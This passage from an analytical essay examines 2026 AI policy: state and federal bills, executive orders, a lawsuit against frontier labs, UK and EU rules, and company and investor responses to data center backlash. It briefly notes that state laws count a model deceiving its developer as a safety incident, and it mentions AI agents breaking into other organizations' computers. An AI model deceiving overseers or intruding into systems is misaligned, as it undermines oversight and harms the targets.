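Illinois has since enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point, on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute usually favors light regulation, so its approval suggests that these laws require little of developers, though it could also mean that they are sensible.

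In all three states, people who wanted more regulation of AI got some. But California and New York dropped stricter provisions, such as a power to stop a dangerous release, before their laws took effect. This fits both the statistical finding that policy often moves in the direction the public wants and Culpepper's view that organized interests settle the details when few voters are paying attention.

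### Congress and the White House in 2026

Congress discussed AI a great deal in 2026 but passed very little. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was proposing a "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

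The administration moved faster. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In September, the administration announced another order and an accord with companies. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

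SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic later accepted deadlines under the accord. By December 31, 2026, each is to hire an outside safety auditor, set up an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

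The Trump administration's de facto AI licensing system is the closest example so far of the hasty policymaking that McGuire and Leicht warn about. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, Conner (2026) complained in October that the administration had not published the framework it was using to review models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

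However, public hostility does not seem to have been the main cause. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the change in the administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Officials frightened by a new model can rush out badly explained rules regardless of public opinion.

### Three federal bills and a lawsuit

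After the election, Democrats proposed stricter federal laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
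| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules on release | No binding federal safety standards | Needs approval in advance | Must meet government safety standards |
| Notable feature | Federal minimum that states can exceed | Full licensing | Liability for models' unintended actions against others |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated research. The act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, by which time a model that companies start training today could be obsolete.

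None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues rightly call that a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable, since the House had passed a ten-year moratorium only 18 months earlier.

None of these bills is law, and they will be hard to pass. Three days after the election, Democrats had 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats, enough to pass a bill in the House but six votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate. So far, one Republican has signed on to one of the bills.

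Some opponents of AI are trying to bypass Congress. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

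If the suit succeeded, it could affect developers more than any bill before Congress. But a judge would have to accept that a general law on business practices allows a court to stop a whole line of research, which is a lot to ask when legislators have considered the subject and chosen something milder. The suit also has little to do with majority opinion, since a few organizations with lawyers could have filed it even if AI were popular.

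### Britain and the European Union

Britain offers a cleaner test than the United States, because a British government with a large majority can pass almost any bill it wants. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won a large majority, but eighteen months later it had not proposed an AI bill, and the minister responsible, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a comprehensive one (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*).

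The public had not lost interest in regulation in the meantime. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that surveyed 1,928 British adults in late 2025. It found that:

- 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, even if that slows things down
- 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important
- 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's
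- 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules

These figures may be too high, because the institute favors stricter rules and people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. But a majority did not agree with the statement about keeping up, even though the same tendency should have raised support for it. Lundgren and Tallberg avoided this problem by having people choose between proposals, and they also found a strong British preference for safety.

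The government seems to have judged that voters would not punish it for breaking this promise, and that growth and investment mattered more. Slow or divided institutions can't explain why nothing passed. On this evidence, developers in a parliamentary country have little to fear from public hostility to AI while few people vote on the issue. They would have much more to fear if many people did, because the same majority could pass a harsh law within weeks.

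The European Union passed a comprehensive law, the AI Act, in 2024 and then began to scale it back. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The same package would loosen European privacy law. Parker called it potentially the greatest reversal of digital rights in a generation. European lawmakers have since delayed and trimmed the act's main provisions.

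The European Union's experience shows that companies can win back ground after a law has passed, as people who would ignore the public might hope. It also shows that a law made calmly and in advance can be badly aimed. The EU began early, as critics of delay recommend, well before most people had heard of large AI models. Legislators still had to add rules for such models at a late stage because the first draft predated ChatGPT.

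### Testing whether backlash makes poor policy

People often call a policy bad when they mean only that they dislike it. We can make the charge more definite by asking whether the rule addresses the harm that people fear, what it costs, and how easily someone can correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

California's SB 53 addresses one real fear, since about eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but it does nothing about jobs, electricity bills or children. Even on AI safety, it may miss a good deal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the California and New York laws generally define a critical safety incident as one that involves actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or a model that deceives its developer. An AI agent that broke into another organization's computers without causing such harm might not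 qualify, although such intrusions were among the most alarming events of 2026.

The law appears to cost developers little. The largest AI developers already had safety policies, so much of the work is writing them up and following them. For the smallest company that the law treats as large, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue ($1 million out of $500 million). A penalty this small probably would not deter a company that badly wanted to break the rules.

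SB 53 does best on ease of correction. It requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year and is designed to produce evidence for later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the means to check. A year on, they want California to get fuller information about serious incidents, strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They support the law, and one of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. But because its supporters can already list its gaps, SB 53 is easier to repair than a law whose effects nobody is measuring.

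The national halt on data center construction proposed by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez addresses complaints about water, land and power more directly than SB 53 addresses any public complaint. But it would also apply in towns that want a data center, the problem that led Maine's governor to veto a much smaller pause. The halt would do less about the dangers of AI itself, because developers could keep training models in existing data centers and build new ones abroad.

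The halt would also be expensive. Holding up all new computing capacity for one year would put the country a year behind, strand equipment and put construction workers out of work. People who want AI to slow down would count the delay as a benefit, but the lost wages are a cost whatever one thinks of AI.

Congress could lift the halt at any time, but doing so would require the approval of both chambers and normally the president. If the halt lasted until Congress passed safeguards, ending it would depend on agreement among politicians who have failed to agree so far. A town's moratorium usually has an end date, and a national moratorium would need one even more.

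Leicht calls the proposal an "ineffective version of an ill-advised idea" and says even its would-be supporters now defend it mainly for the message it sends. That is harsh, but the proposal does badly on cost and at best moderately on the other two questions. Someone who thinks AI has a good chance of killing everyone could reply that a year's delay is a small sacrifice, and that most voters would support a delay only because of local bills and water.

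AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and some people would tax companies for each one, partly to help workers whom AI replaces. But an organization that keeps all its workers could owe more than one that replaces some. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tax is $1 per million tokens. A company that replaces a clerk earning $50,000 with an AI system that uses 200 million tokens a year would pay $200. A school that keeps all its teachers and gives its pupils an AI tutor that uses 2 billion tokens a year would pay $2,000.

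A tax high enough to save the clerk's job would have to cancel the company's saving:

$50,000 ÷ 200 = $250 per million tokens

At that rate the school would owe $500,000. The tax depends on the amount of text, not the number of jobs lost, so no single rate can treat both cases sensibly. A fixed rate would also need constant revision as token prices change. The $1 tax adds 10% to the cost if a million tokens sell for $10, but doubles it if the price falls to $1. And a company could avoid the tax by running an open model on its own computers, unless inspectors counted the tokens there too.

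Supporters can answer that the tax is meant to raise money, not to save the clerk's job. A tax linked to AI use would raise the most when AI is spreading fastest, which may be when displaced workers most need help. Some of the defects are also easy to fix. For example, a tax set as a percentage of revenue needs no adjustment when prices fall, and Dario Amodei suggested to Axios in 2025 that perhaps 3% of a developer's revenue from each use could go to the government.

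Leicht thinks that raising corporate income tax across the board would be just as popular as a token tax, and would rather persuade the politicians likely to propose token taxes to do that instead. This wouldn't require counting tokens, but it would affect companies that have nothing to do with AI and miss a developer that spends everything it earns. Its popularity is also uncertain, because the three-country experiment found that gloomy messages increased support for a tax specifically on firms that use robots.

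These three examples partly support the warning about backlash. The best-designed rule came out of expert committees and negotiation. The two that best match popular anger are clumsy, but neither has passed. The laws that have passed are mild, and if they fail it will probably be because they did too little. McGuire predicted a reaction that was both too weak to protect people and ruinous for the industry. So far there is some evidence that the reaction is too weak, but none that it is ruining the industry.

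### Whether crude pressure makes careful laws possible

Defenders of blunt proposals often accept that no one should enact them as written. They argue that a company will not support a moderate law while it expects no law at all, so someone has to make the alternative look worse. Leicht partly agrees, and advises people who want regulation to use the threat of populism to force an early compromise without encouraging populism itself. This is difficult because the threat works only if companies believe that someone, in this case Sanders, will carry it out.

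California's experience is the best support for the argument. SB 1047 was far stricter than the industry would accept, and it failed. Many of the same concerns then led to an expert report on frontier AI policy and, a year after the bill failed, to SB 53. Without the fight over SB 1047, there might have been neither a report nor a law. But SB 1047 came from a legislator and groups worried about AI safety, when hardly any voters were thinking about the subject. The case shows that an ambitious bill can prepare the way for a modest one, but it doesn't show that public anger can do the same.

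The FRONTIER Act, a more recent case, changed as public pressure was growing. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it do more harm than good. By July, the sponsors had narrowed the preemption to new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan proposed letting every stronger state law stand.

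Each version gave the states more, and the last one removed Bullock's main objection. The election probably contributed to that change, since Trahan's party had just won the House. The new version is more acceptable to people who want strict rules, but Obernolte has not signed on to it, so the bill has lost its Republican co-sponsor. Pressure may have improved the bill's text but made it less likely to pass.

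Pressure can also provoke a counterattack. Colorado passed the broadest state AI law of its time, well before most states had passed anything. The law became the standard example for people who wanted to preempt all state AI laws, and it was the only one that Trump's order singled out for criticism. Colorado ended up with a weaker law, and other states face a federal task force looking for laws to challenge.

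## How companies and investors have responded

Companies can change their conduct before any law requires it. Spending to change hostile opinion is evidence that they think it could hurt them, because they would otherwise have no reason to spend the money. They could still be wrong about the danger, and a promise that costs them little suggests only mild worry. Super PAC donations show that some developers take politicians seriously, but their dealings with communities are better evidence of how seriously they take the public.

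### What executives have said

Some executives were slow to notice the backlash. Axios found that the bad polls surprised people running several leading AI labs. The head of an AI email company told Axios "We don't really see that" when asked about the backlash.

Sam Altman of OpenAI noticed the public's hostility earlier than most. In March 2026 he told a BlackRock infrastructure summit that AI was not popular in the United States, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼承认民众讨厌数据中心* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* that Altman told *Time* in August, "Clearly, people hate data centers."

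Altman has acknowledged the public hostility that polls show, but his explanation for it seems to have changed. In September he said the industry had explained itself badly (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits*). Better advertising would fix that if it were the whole problem. Two weeks after the midterms, he said that the way companies build data centers and deal with communities "is not working for people." *OpenAI boss Altman acknowledges public anger over data centres* (Kitson 2026) also quotes him as calling it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people cures and cheaper products in exchange for their control over the future.

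Hostility has changed the terms OpenAI offers, but apparently not how much it wants to build. Sachin Katti, the executive in charge of computing, told *Time*, "If anything, we should have bought a lot more." By September 2025 OpenAI had almost 7 gigawatts of planned capacity. Osmonbekov lists later projects in Michigan, Georgia and Ohio that add roughly another 12 gigawatts, though the figures for the three states don't all measure the same thing.

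### Promises about electricity bills

Most of the early promises were about household electricity bills. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask regulators to charge its AI data centers enough to cover the power plants and grid upgrades they need. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft presented this as a response to political and community pushback, which suggests the company sees local opposition as a threat to its business.

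OpenAI followed a week later, committing in *Stargate Community* (2026) to "paying our own way on energy" at the campuses in its Stargate data center program.

Anthropic made a broader promise in February. It pointed out that data centers can raise electricity bills both because the grid needs new lines and substations to connect them and because their extra demand pushes up the market price of power. In *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's promise to pay for all the necessary grid upgrades and, where it has not brought enough new generation online, to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects."

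The second part is hard to check because nobody can observe what the price of power would have been without the data center. The amount the company owes therefore depends heavily on who makes the estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a data center raises the price by half a cent per kilowatt-hour in a region with a million households, each using 900 kilowatt-hours a month. Each household pays an extra 900 × $0.005 = $4.50 a month, and together they pay an extra $54 million a year. If the company's experts put the effect at a fifth of a cent, the company owes only $21.6 million, and the households pay the other $32.4 million.

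On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to supply or buy enough new power for their data centers and to pay for the infrastructure, according to the American Public Power Association. In July more than 200 utilities, developers, cooperatives and states joined them, according to the White House (*President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, 2026).

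President Trump said at the signing that data centers "need some PR help," according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*. The law firm Perkins Coie calls the pledge a "purely voluntary framework" and adds that grid operators and state regulators are writing their own rules for large power users. A company that expects to pay these costs anyway loses little by promising to pay them now.

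The commitments differ mainly in what happens if a company breaks them:

| Commitment | What it covers | What holds the company to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | New power and grid upgrades | Reputation |
| OpenAI's August letter to the governor of Texas | Power costs, water, noise and information, without figures | Reputation |
| Special electricity rate proposed for a Wisconsin campus | All the power infrastructure built for the site | State regulators, if they approve the rate |
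| Community benefit agreement | Whatever the community negotiates | A contract |

The Wisconsin rate is the most convincing of OpenAI's examples because its partners would have to pay it even if public anger faded. Community benefit agreements can also bind a developer. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the business and human rights institute IHRB, recommends these agreements because communities often report that companies consult them but do not listen. It concedes that the agreements depend on a community's bargaining power, which a poor county with few other offers may lack.

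### OpenAI's compact

On November 5, two days after the midterms, OpenAI published a National Community Compact in which it promises to pay for its electricity and grid upgrades, use less power when the grid is under strain, and give financial guarantees so that other customers don't pay if it cancels a project. According to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026), the company will also publish construction plans and noise projections before building, and stop asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, apart from narrow protections for security and trade secrets. Each site will get its own published terms and a yearly update.

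The compact covers future sites that OpenAI owns and operates, which excludes many of its largest campuses because other companies are developing them. Oracle and Related Digital are building the Michigan campus, and SB Energy is developing the Ohio campus. OpenAI has promised Ohio a separate compact and annual reports on hiring, water and energy, but residents elsewhere would need to check which company owns the buildings before relying on the national compact.

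OpenAI says it was working on the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). That is believable, since two days is very little time to write a compact and a policy paper. But its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action." The opposition had been growing for well over a year by then, so OpenAI could have started work before the vote and still have been responding to those concerns.

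Some of the response is publicity. OpenAI now calls its data centers "compute campuses." In *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, Sataua (2026) found little enthusiasm for the name among people who work on persuasion. The brand strategist Allen Adamson said, "You can’t rename your way out of a problem." He thought a new name works best after the product has improved.

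Some of these responses are expensive. OpenAI says it has committed $80 million beyond its taxes to Effingham County, Georgia, including $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students. That is a large sum for a county, but only 0.16% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centers. A company could consider spending on this scale worthwhile without being very worried about the public.

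OpenAI has also asked lawmakers to restrict nondisclosure agreements and require every developer to cover its own electricity costs. A law would go further than a pledge and prevent free-riding, because a company that behaved well would not lose ground to rivals that avoided the costs. It might also benefit a rich company by burdening smaller competitors. Either way, OpenAI would have little reason to propose regulation if it thought public hostility would never lead to any.

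### Whether the promises have worked

The promises have shown little sign so far of changing opinion. An Echelon Insights poll in June, three months after the White House signing, found that 27% of voters would support an AI data center in their community, fewer than would support any other project in the poll, including a nuclear plant. Opposition kept rising in Heatmap Pro's poll, and in November voters sided with opponents in nearly every local contest. Executives privately told Axios that they could not find a message that would shift opinion fast enough.

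Opposition might have risen even faster without the pledges, and many people have probably never heard of them. Offers to particular officials and towns are a better test, and two of OpenAI's have not gone well.

Early in August, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for data centers in Texas. OpenAI (2026) wrote to him on August 7 that its projects would cover their own costs, use water carefully and work with their neighbors, and that his standards "largely reflect practices already embedded" in its work. Six weeks later, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. He was in a hard race for reelection, so perhaps no letter could have changed his mind. But OpenAI was largely promising to continue what it said it already did, which gave him very little to show voters.

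OpenAI said in January that the campus in Saline, Michigan, would pay for its own battery storage and that its design should keep other customers' rates from rising, but protesters were still gathering there at the end of July. The township board had voted down the rezoning in September 2025. The developer and the landowners sued, and the resulting settlement allowed construction to go ahead.

There is no clear case yet of a county approving a data center because of one of these pledges. The November compact is too recent to judge.

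### Who gains

Critics think publicity cannot work because people have correctly understood who benefits. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, one of the groups suing to stop work on the most advanced models, argues that billionaires get the gains from AI while communities bear the burdens. He dismisses Meta's academy for construction trades, Anthropic's program placing young people in nonprofits, and OpenAI and Microsoft's training for teachers as a "rehabilitation campaign." He says they may help some people but leave the business unchanged.

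The distribution of money partly supports his view. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* cites a report that 600 OpenAI employees recently sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of $11 million each. The total is more than 80 times what the company has promised Effingham County.

The industry replies that communities do benefit from data centers. Meta points to thousands of jobs and a larger tax base. In response to the complaint that the jobs end with construction, OpenAI argues that its campuses will keep needing skilled workers and local suppliers because it regularly replaces the hardware. People who favor a local data center most often mention jobs, so the jobs argument seems to persuade some people. The broader case that communities benefit is less persuasive in states that give data centers large tax exemptions.

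But local benefits only reach people near a site, and most Americans who oppose data centers don't live near one. *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, a July 2026 Platformer column by Casey Newton, argues that AI's costs to everyone else are growing faster than the industry's plans to deal with them. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.) For example, data centers are buying up most of the world's memory chips, and Apple has raised the prices of some computers by as much as 25%. Community compacts won't reimburse families in cities without data centers for that increase.

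Newton mentions that the labs are also funding a $500 million effort to test wage insurance and other ways of helping workers through the change. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly $600 billion that Goldman Sachs expects American companies to invest in AI this year. The experiment is unlikely to reassure people who fear for their jobs.

Workers at Samsung Electronics in South Korea won a larger share of the company's profits from AI chips by threatening to strike. Samsung's stock price rose when it reached a deal with them, apparently because investors preferred sharing the money to fighting over it. But Samsung's workers had a union, and most American workers who worry about AI have neither a union nor an employer that makes AI.

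### What investors think

SpaceX, which owns an AI business, warned investors about the backlash in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares. It said that if people see AI as very disruptive to society, government restrictions, "societal concerns or unrest," or both could follow and seriously harm the business.

The warning is weak evidence that SpaceX is worried. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out an important risk but can hardly complain that it listed too many, so lawyers include almost anything plausible. The warning gives no probability, cost or date. It would be stronger evidence if SpaceX had also set money aside for the risk or changed its plans.

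Analysts' notes are slightly stronger evidence, since no law requires banks to write them. Morgan Stanley's strategists found that public anger about AI was a major topic in their meetings with American investors, especially anger over job losses and electricity bills. Jefferies analysts wrote that canceled projects and opposition to data centers were "sapping confidence." But according to Kitson, Dan Ives, an analyst known for optimism about technology companies, now expects that 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned American data centers will never be built. Investors who expect demand to keep growing can tolerate that loss.

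Investors have kept buying shares in AI companies. On November 19, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. The offering came 16 days after voters rejected data centers across the country and a week after Public Citizen and other groups sued Anthropic and its rivals.

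It would be easy to conclude that investors think the backlash is harmless. But a high price can include a serious political risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company would be worth $1,000 billion if governments left it alone and $600 billion under a harsh law, and that investors put the chance of the law at 10%:

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 600 = $960 billion

The risk lowers the price by only 4%. If the loss is ten years away and investors discount the future at 10% a year, the risk lowers the price by about 1.5%.

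Good news can also hide a growing risk. Suppose the company releases a better model that makes it worth 10% more with or without the law, and the chance of the law doubles to 20%:

0.8 × 1,100 + 0.2 × 660 = $1,012 billion

The share price has risen about 5% even though the political danger has doubled. So when a share price rises, investors may think the risk is small or far off, or they may take it seriously but expect growth to outweigh it.

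Anthropic's share price has moved far too much for an effect of that size to be detectable. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by December 4. Anthropic may also be an unusual case, because it has paid to elect candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards and may expect moderate regulation to hurt it less than its competitors.

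Overall spending on data centers partly reflects decisions that companies can no longer reverse. Six of the largest technology companies have nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments and about as much again in leases, much of it for AI, according to a Financial Times count cited by Axios. They will owe most of that money even if counties refuse them permits, so their continued spending is poor evidence that they consider opposition harmless. A company that has already paid for its chips also has good reason to offer the next county better terms.
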